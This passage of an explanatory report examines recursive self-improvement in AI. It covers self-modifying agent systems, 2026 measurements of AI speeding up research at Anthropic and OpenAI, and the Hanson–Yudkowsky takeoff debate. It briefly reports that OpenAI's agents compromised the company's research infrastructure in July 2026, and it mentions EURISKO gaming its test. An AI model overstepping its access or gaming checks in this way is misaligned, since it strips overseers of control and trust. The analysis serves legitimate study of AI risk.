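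| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The language model, the benchmarks, the archive and the way it chooses parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The language model, the benchmarks and the way it judges family branches |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people give it, including some used to train Gemini | The language models during a run, the scoring program and the search procedure |
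| Hyperagents | The agent and its procedure for modifying itself | The language model and the outside tests |

Only the Gödel machine comes close to having no protected meta level, and nobody has built a practical one. The people who built the working systems had good reason to keep the test fixed, as EURISKO's cheating rule showed. Removing the outside test also works poorly. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback.

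The fixed language model is a more serious limitation, because it decides what might be wrong with an agent and how to fix it. The Darwin Gödel Machine could give its model better tools and instructions, but the model itself did not change over 80 rounds. In this respect the system resembles Engelbart's team, whose software kept improving while its members' brains stayed the same. The paper describing the system says that agents could in principle rewrite the programs that train their models, but it leaves this for later work because training is so expensive.

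Freezing the model also leaves the test of Lenat's explanation incomplete. Language models seem to have fixed part of EURISKO's problem, since the newer agents can make large changes to their own code without always breaking it. But Lenat's theory was that learning speeds up as a program's knowledge grows, and a frozen model's knowledge doesn't grow. The agent's code can record a few lessons from earlier rounds, but the model learns nothing permanent. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to retrain the model as part of the loop. The large AI laboratories retrain their models regularly, with growing help from the models, but people still direct the work.

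## How much does AI now speed up AI research?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much their models help build the next ones. Depending on the figure, AI does about a quarter of the work or more than 80%, and it makes people four times as productive or makes research go less than twice as fast. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things. It helps to ask separately how much of the work AI does, how much faster research goes as a result, and how much faster still it would go if the AI got a little better.

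Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and an AI takes over all the coding and finishes it instantly. A project that took ten weeks now takes seven, so research goes a modest 1.4 times as fast. An AI twice as good at coding would speed up research no further, because there is no coding time left to save. The feedback elasticity (e) depends on how much further progress in AI speeds up research, so a company can report a very high share of AI-written code while its improvement loop stays weak.

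Counting code can also mislead because people ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code would be of little value.

### How much of the work does AI do?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

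A broader measure gives a much smaller share. In September, Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but generous ratings are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

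OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counts hours instead. It reports that before June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, and that by mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. AI therefore accounted for about three-quarters of all hours worked by mid-August, but an hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's.

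In October the agents completed without help about 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained. People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September report.

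These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. Researchers presumably chose tasks they expected an agent to manage, so the rates would probably be lower across all of AI research.

### Can AI tell which experiments are worth running?

AI is already very good at research when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. (These factors depend on how slow the original code was, so nobody should expect a 52-fold speed-up in real training.)

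Anthropic has also had agents work on a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

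A model's ability to choose good research steps without a scoring rule is harder to test. Favaro and Clark describe a test that used 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various models were given the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

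Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the model would win about 42% overall. Nobody knows the real mix, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. It suggests that judgement is improving like other skills, but more slowly than the ability to make code run fast.

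### From faster people to faster research

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to agree. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study that found AI made software engineers less productive, and a 2026 survey of technical workers that found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

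Even if each person really became four times as productive, research would not move four times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through more productive staff would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very hard to believe and offers a guess that a fivefold gain in researchers' working speed would be enough.

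If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain in speed would make progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's. The same survey answer is therefore consistent with a large or a small acceleration, and the survey can't be used to determine which is right.

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI made its research significantly faster overall but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate for the speed-up factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

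### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5, 2026.

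METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models had improved, rather than asking how productive people felt. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR settled on a factor of about two, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

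METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times its old level, so the extra help from AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to what Anthropic said in August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

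The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster.

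The pace of AI progress has roughly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was around the time laboratories began to concentrate on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly all of METR's baseline period comes after that change, so the acceleration METR reports would be a second one. But the 2024 acceleration shows that a single good idea about how to train models can have as large an effect as the one METR attributes mostly to AI.

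METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that whatever doubled the pace on well-specified tasks will also work on poorly specified ones, including deciding what to research. The doubling METR reported is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research by a meaningful amount, but much weaker evidence about whether the speed-up will be self-reinforcing.

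### Is the feedback strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues roughly estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The 15% comes from past growth rates. Each year, algorithms have become about three times as efficient, and research effort, meaning researchers and their computing power combined, has also roughly tripled. So far, research effort has had to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress steady. For AI to replace that growth in researchers and computing power, a threefold gain in efficiency would have to improve AI enough to triple research effort by itself.

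The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, so a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points. Tripling research effort in 7 steps requires an increase of about 15% per step, or closer to 17% with exact compounding.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain was about 9% per point. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is roughly 9% compounded 16 times. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

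### What could move the estimate?

The 9% figure relies on the fourfold gain reported in the staff survey, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. Research also needs inputs other than labour, so a given gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by less. Both corrections make self-sustaining acceleration look further away.

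However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9%, but the last 4 points would each have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising, since a slightly better model matters more once it can do useful research, but they have not measured how fast.

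The threshold is just as uncertain. The table shows how it changes with the growth rates of efficiency and effort. The first row is the original calculation.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency, which covers all the improvements in how companies train models, though other estimates are nearer threefold. If the tenfold estimate is right, even 9% would be enough. The tenfold growth in effort is hypothetical, but effort may well have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in that much more effort for the same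 progress, each unit of effort achieves less, and AI has to contribute more to keep the loop going.

Tadepalli's separate model also depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. In his simulations, acceleration sustained itself 85% of the time when that rate was in the fastest fifth of the range he considered, but never when it was in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Companies could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how much computing power they used to train their recent models.

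The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm raises capability as much as an equivalent increase in computing power. Some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so they would achieve less on a fixed stock of chips, which would raise the threshold above 15%. Chan and colleagues also say the gains from automation are below the threshold and approaching it, but they cite this calculation, so their estimate is not independent.

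A loop below the threshold can still speed up, as METR found at Anthropic, because outside inputs are growing so fast. Staff at the leading laboratories has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI computing power about 3.3-fold. Separating the effect of these inputs from self-sustaining acceleration would require knowing how fast progress would be if hiring and chip purchases stopped, and no company is likely to stop them to find out.

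### What do people still do?

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its records of agent activity are consistent with this. Between January and August 2026, researchers used agents more for every kind of research activity, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, apparently because those researchers now ask an agent.

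As AI does more of the work, the tasks left to humans take up a larger share of the time. Anthropic's engineers now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic has responded by having Claude check every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Automated review relieves part of the bottleneck, but people still have to decide how far to trust it.

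Besides people's time, computing power and data also limit AI research. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. More computing power requires chips, data centres and electricity, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Data can be just as important. Some researchers think that most of what looks like better algorithms is better training data. Companies have to buy some of this data from outside experts, though AI may learn to produce more of it.

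Safety problems have also slowed the work. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it further restricted its Astra model, and computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week. But researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

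AI researchers disagree about whether limits like these will hold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen broadly expected AI to become very good at programming and then gradually take over research. They disagreed about what would happen next, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about what the newest models can do, but they may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

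Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is a poor guide to the profession, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and ten of those who did came through personal contacts or recommendations. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then do everything they could to remove the humans. Anthropic's automated code reviewer is a small step toward doing so.

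### Which kind of recursive self-improvement is this?

AI contributes to its own improvement, so current practice easily meets the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, as most technologies do.

Current AI research also meets the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, that AI improves the process by which people and AI systems improve AI. Claude and OpenAI's agents write research code, run experiments, find faults in training runs and check each other's work, and each new model does these jobs better than the last. This goes further than agents that rewrite their own tools, because the language model is replaced too. If METR is roughly right, AI is noticeably speeding up progress, not only increasing the amount of code. People still do part of the work, and the best available estimate is that the process would slow down without more people, chips and money.

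Current practice does not meet the most demanding definition, full autonomy, because people still choose the goals and judge the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says even that system would work under human supervision.

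## Can past cases forecast a process that has no precedent?

AI has noticeably sped up AI research for only a year or two, which is too short a record to show whether the acceleration will sustain itself. Forecasters who want a longer record have to use one from another process. Hanson thinks even a loosely related record is a safer guide than a detailed argument about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky thinks a record is no longer a guide once the process that produced it has changed.

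### Why trust the record?

A homeowner who predicts how long her new kitchen will take from how long her neighbours' kitchens took is using what psychologists call the outside view. If she added up the builder's estimates for each stage, she would be using the inside view. Yudkowsky describes research in which people predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Their predictions tended to be far too optimistic, and picturing where, when and how they would shop made them worse. The date they had finished the year before was a better guide. Similarly, people who plan a project often predict its length less accurately than experienced outsiders who know none of the details.

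Hanson applied this lesson to AI in a 2008 blog post. He wrote that errors build up quickly in a detailed argument, and that people warned of this usually reply that their own case is an exception, as enthusiasts for internet companies did during the dotcom boom. He was also wary of new concepts that nobody had first tried on familiar problems, such as Yudkowsky's levels of optimisation.

### A forecast from past accelerations

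Hanson's 2008 forecast in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides history into eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate. Hanson had already fitted the human eras to 54 estimates of world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he also added the growth of animal brains as an earlier era for comparison.

| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings by 2008 |
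|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting economy | 250,000 years | about 140-fold | 9 |
| Farming economy | 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industrial economy | 15 years | 60-fold | 10 |

Hanson expected that if the next jump in growth resembled the last two, the world economy would grow 60 to 250 times as fast, doubling every week to month. If the transition were as gradual as the one to industry, output would start to double every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal. Output might then grow a millionfold within two more years. The industrial era has already lasted for more doublings than the hunting or farming eras did, so another jump looks overdue. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the jump should come by about 2075.

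Hanson guessed that the cause would be software copies of human brains. These would not need to be cleverer than people, because the ability to manufacture skilled workers would alone speed up growth enormously. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's AI revolution as "a gradual affair". It would be gradual in the sense that many inventors and firms would contribute to it, but the economy would still change quickly, doubling every month.

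The forecast is less firm than it looks, because it depends on the doubling time assumed for industry. Dividing the table's 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from 6.3 years, which Hanson's earlier paper estimated on the assumption that the industrial era had not yet reached full speed. Growth has since slowed instead. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by Christiano, world output took 15 years to double up to 1975, then 20 years, and then more than 20.

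The choice of model matters even more. Hanson fitted two models with the same number of adjustable parameters to the same data. The one he preferred had an average error of 1.7% and put the next doubling time at 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other had an average error of 1.8% and allowed anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but the longest of these doubling times is 160 times the shortest.

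One can also read the same history without any eras. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0, beginning with 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks more like one long acceleration, which ended in the 1970s, than like a jump between two steady rates. Hanson had tested a simple curve of continuous acceleration and found that it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%. (It would also have made world output infinite in 2004.)

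A forecaster therefore has to decide how to read the record before getting a number from it, and that decision is itself inside-view reasoning. Yudkowsky complains that a forecast as specific as Hanson's requires more knowledge than anyone has. He admits that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious argument, but the gap between the two models supports him here.

Hanson may have accepted that his sequence of eras might not continue. In *The Weak Inside View*, a post from their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if it didn't. A reply that appears to be Hanson's put the chance of this at between a quarter and a half.

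### The Lucas critique

In 2013, Yudkowsky drew his main objection from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the observations came from a period when America's central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank stopped doing so, employers and workers began to expect higher prices and changed their behaviour, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

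The economist Robert Lucas drew a general lesson from this in 1976, which economists call the Lucas critique. A pattern in people's behaviour lasts only while its causes stay the same, so anyone who plans to change those causes has to model them directly.

Yudkowsky argues that chips improved at the steady rate of Moore's law because engineers kept thinking of ways to improve them, and those engineers' brains all ran at the same speed. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power continued at the old pace past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it.

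Yudkowsky saw no reason why these rates should match. He imagined minds that think a million times as fast as ours, which may be physically possible because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. In about 21 hours, such minds would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. If they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, they would have done the equivalent of 1.5 million years of human thinking about it. He wrote in 2008 that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers.

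This argument implies only that progress would speed up, not by how much. Yudkowsky calls it a weak inside view, and he accepts the outside view where causes have not changed. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended Moore's law to 2015.

A reader of the post objected that computers were already doing more of the design work in each generation of chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened because the extra help had only kept up with the growing difficulty. People who had bet on faster or slower progress had generally lost to people who just extended the graph. This is a good objection to the idea that any feedback will speed up progress, but the engineers themselves never got faster, as in Naam's example of Intel.

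### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky calculates what happens when the engineers do get faster. Suppose a team doubles the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the team members are programs running on the latest chips, the second doubling takes only 9 months and the third 4.5. As in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, here 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months.

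He also gives a version in which the chips improve continuously. Let y be the amount of thinking time the engineers have had. Chip speed grows exponentially with thinking time, so it is e^y (where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the feedback elasticity). The engineers run on the chips, so their thinking time builds up at the speed of the chips:

y′ = e^y

The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c is a constant. Chip speed is then 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches c. If chip speed starts out doubling every 18 months, this happens after 26 months. This is sooner than in the first version because the engineers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

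Yudkowsky does not believe either figure. He offers the calculation as a "fully-as-naive extrapolation" in the opposite direction from Kurzweil's chart, and expects real chips to run into physical limits, possibly before progress followed even roughly this curve. He keeps only the qualitative point that engineers who can speed up their own thinking should work much faster than those who can't.

The calculation assumes that chips never get harder to improve, which is false. Research on chips had to grow 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep Moore's law going. The elasticity worked out earlier from that figure implies that each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. Engineers running on their own chips would then finish each doubling in 57% of the time of the last, instead of 50%. The doublings would take 18 months, 10.3, 5.9 and so on, which add up to 42 months instead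 of 36, so the calculation would still reach infinity, only six months later.

The acceleration would be cancelled completely only if each doubling took twice as much research as the one before. If that had been true in the past, chip research would have had to grow about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yudkowsky relays Carl Shulman's observation that Intel would then have needed 343 million employees, far more than it has. The difficulty could still rise more steeply in the future, but Yudkowsky says it would take a "miraculous irregularity" for this to happen just as AIs took over the research.

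Two other assumptions weaken the argument more. One is that better chips make engineers think faster. Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which continued after the speed of individual processors stopped keeping pace in 2004. A chip with twice as many transistors may let twice as many AI engineers work at once without making any of them faster. Yudkowsky himself expects extra workers to be worth less than faster ones, since some work has to be done in order.

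The other assumption is that producing a new chip takes only thought. Suppose instead that 3 of the first 18 months go on manufacturing, which faster thinking can't shorten. The first three doublings then take 18, 10.5 and 6.75 months. After 36 months the chips are eight times as fast as at the start, compared with four times under human engineers and infinitely fast in the original calculation. The doubling time keeps falling towards a minimum of three months, so progress would end up six times as fast as Moore's law, a large but finite speedup.

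Yudkowsky would not expect an AI to wait for new chips. He points out that if gains can be reinvested, a 0.1% return in an hour is far better than a 100-fold return in a year. The hourly gains would compound to about 6,300-fold over the year. An AI should therefore improve its software first, for as long as improvements last. Forethought also expects AI to automate the software loop first, because that loop has the shortest delays.

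### Must a loop either stall or explode?

In 2008 Yudkowsky also argued that an AI improving itself should either stall almost at once or improve explosively. Natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace while hardly changing itself. Brains, also hardly changing, had then improved technology at an exponential pace or slightly faster. He saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns in either case. He reasoned that if the products now started to improve the process, every irregularity in the returns would be amplified. Weak systems such as the self-optimising compiler and EURISKO would run out of improvements, and stronger ones would improve explosively. Progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require the rate of diminishing returns to fall within a narrow range.

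In *Hard Takeoff*, another post from that year, Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of such an event, yet he was confident that it wouldn't be gradual. A reader pointed out the tension between these claims. Yudkowsky replied that it is hard to predict exactly where an asteroid will go, but much easier to estimate the size of the small region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. This answer is reasonable if he is right that a gradual takeoff would require similarly narrow conditions.

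In the equation used earlier, dA/dt = c × A^e, perfectly steady exponential growth requires a feedback elasticity of exactly 1, which Ord notes economists call a "knife-edge" solution. But a loop that eventually explodes need not do so suddenly. The loop with an elasticity of 1.5 that starts out growing by 10% a year becomes infinite after 20 years. It first completes a doubling within four years at about year ten, and within a single year at about year seventeen and a half. People living through it would see years of fast but manageable growth before the explosion.

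If gradual progress means years of warning rather than perfectly steady growth, it can therefore happen under a much wider range of conditions than it seems. Yudkowsky can rule out those years of warning only if the AI's improvement cycles are also very short or the returns change abruptly.

### Mediocre before great

Christiano argued in 2018 that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. He did not expect progress to be slow, however. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The loop described above would qualify.

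AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of an audio player to show why powerful new software need not cause a jump. A company can copy a new player to millions of machines at almost no cost, but on each machine it replaces one that was only slightly worse. If an AI with human-level ability suddenly appeared today, copying it would cause a jump, but only because it was already far ahead of everything else.

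Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that mediocre self-improvement might come first by only a month, or even an hour. He noted that a nuclear pile behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He added that humans went from being poor at improving their mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution.

The example of the pile supports him less than it seems to. A loop with k at 0.999 eventually levels off at 1,000 times its first improvement, while a loop at 1.001 keeps growing. After 100 cycles, however, they have gained 95 and 105 times the first improvement, so they would be hard to tell apart. The second loop takes about 693 cycles to double its gain per cycle. That is 173 years if each cycle is a three-month training run, but less than 12 hours if each cycle lasts a minute. Crossing 1 therefore has a sudden effect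 only if the cycles are short or k soon rises well above 1.

So far, events have gone the way Christiano expected. AI had been modestly speeding up research at the leading laboratories for months before anyone reported that the process could sustain itself. Yudkowsky could reply that this is not the loop he meant, because people still make the main decisions. That reply would weaken if AI gradually took over those decisions too and progress sped up without a jump.

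AI Impacts tried to settle the matter with a base rate for sudden jumps in progress. It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, made a jump worth a little over five years in 2007. Jumps worth more than about ten years seem to be rare. When AI Impacts wrote its assessment, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely ones. It found no argument that AI would be different convincing, though it called the question open.

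AI Impacts points out that each step of an intelligence explosion would be only a little faster than the last, so the explosion would not strictly be a jump. Like Hanson, it objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world. It would change its mind if someone gave a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if measurements of the parts of the loop implied very fast growth. Economists have since begun to make such measurements, but their rough results are too close to the threshold to support confidence either way.

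The base rate has the weakness that Lucas identified. It comes from technologies that people invented at the speed of human thought, and the question is what happens when that changes. It is better evidence against a sudden jump in the next year or two, while people still do an essential part of the research, than against one after they no longer do.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden gain in ability is the human species. Our brains have about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and he thinks we get far more than four times as much from them. No number of chimpanzees could do the work of one engineer. He attributes most of the difference to better design, since evolution would have needed much less time to produce us if enlarging an earlier brain had been enough. If he is right, a modest improvement to an AI's design could also make it far more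 capable, even without recursion.

AI Impacts extends Christiano's objection, discussed earlier, that evolution selects for fitness and not for intelligence. It is unclear whether early humans were much better than their ancestors at surviving and getting along with one another, which is what evolution rewarded. Their success might look sudden only because we judge it by science and industry. A developer aiming at scientific and industrial skills all along could probably have made a chimp-sized brain that was like ours but somewhat worse. On this view, AI developers should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

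Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes and outwit other people were general enough to build a nuclear power station. He thinks chimpanzees lack that generality, and he doubts that an AI developer could reach it by adding one skill after another.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gain was in individual brains at all. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success mainly to language, which lets a group share and keep what its members discover. A child raised without other people would not invent much. If this is right, the lesson for AI is about how well systems share knowledge, not how clever each one is. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would influence Hanson's view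 of intelligence, as would more examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

The evolution of human intelligence is weak evidence for both sides. It is one event, and only a species that had become intelligent could discuss it. It is also not an example of recursive self-improvement, because early humans did not redesign their brains. We might learn from their history that small changes in design can have large effects, but not whether a mind that makes such changes to itself would keep finding more.

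### What carries over?

People who take the outside view of AI often disagree about which past cases to use. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose farming and industry. A contributor to an online forum chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky thinks this disagreement is a warning sign. He thinks past cases forecast a new case well when it resembles them about as closely as they resemble one another, as this Christmas resembles earlier ones. Farming and industry both had human inventors, which an AI that does its own research would lack.

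He would rather model the causes behind each growth curve, so that one model could explain them all. This is a good aim, but causal models can also go wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated ones are hard to fit to limited data. Ord has done much of this kind of modelling and remains uncertain. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he says that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that such an explosion is a credible possibility.

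Some lessons of the past, most clearly those about bottlenecks, don't depend on who does the inventing. Hanson points out that manufacturing makes up less than 10% of the American economy, so even a miraculous new way of making things would leave the other 90% untouched. If manufacturing cost nothing, the same resources could produce only about 11% more. That arithmetic would be the same if an AI had invented the machines. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so Hanson expects a technology that replaces human labour to have a far larger effect.

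Past cases also give good reason to expect diminishing returns, although how strong they look depends on the units. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for each steady rise in their Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but Ord notes that the rating is itself logarithmic. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing speed. Its rating was only 19% higher, but a 500-point lead means odds of about 18 to 1. A forecaster extrapolating from chess has to decide which of these measures resembles progress in AI research.

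Past transitions also began on a small scale. Hanson notes that farming populations had been growing fast for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In 1750, the growth of journals was a better guide to the next economic growth rate than the growth of the economy as a whole, though Hanson treats the match as only weak evidence.

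The equivalent today might be the supply of computing power for AI, which has been doubling about every seven months. A forecaster could look there for an acceleration, but fast growth alone doesn't show whether one will come, because most things that grow much faster than the economy slow down before they can transform it.

Older cases can't show how quickly returns diminish when the researcher improves along with the product. Hanson's 54 estimates of world output, the records of machine tools and Moore's law all come from economies run by human brains. A farmer can learn very little about how wheat responds to extra rain from a century of equally wet years. He would learn more from two or three years with different rainfall, even if the harvests were hard to measure. The closest equivalent in AI research is the period since 2025, in which laboratories have regularly replaced some of their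 researchers' work with that of a better model.
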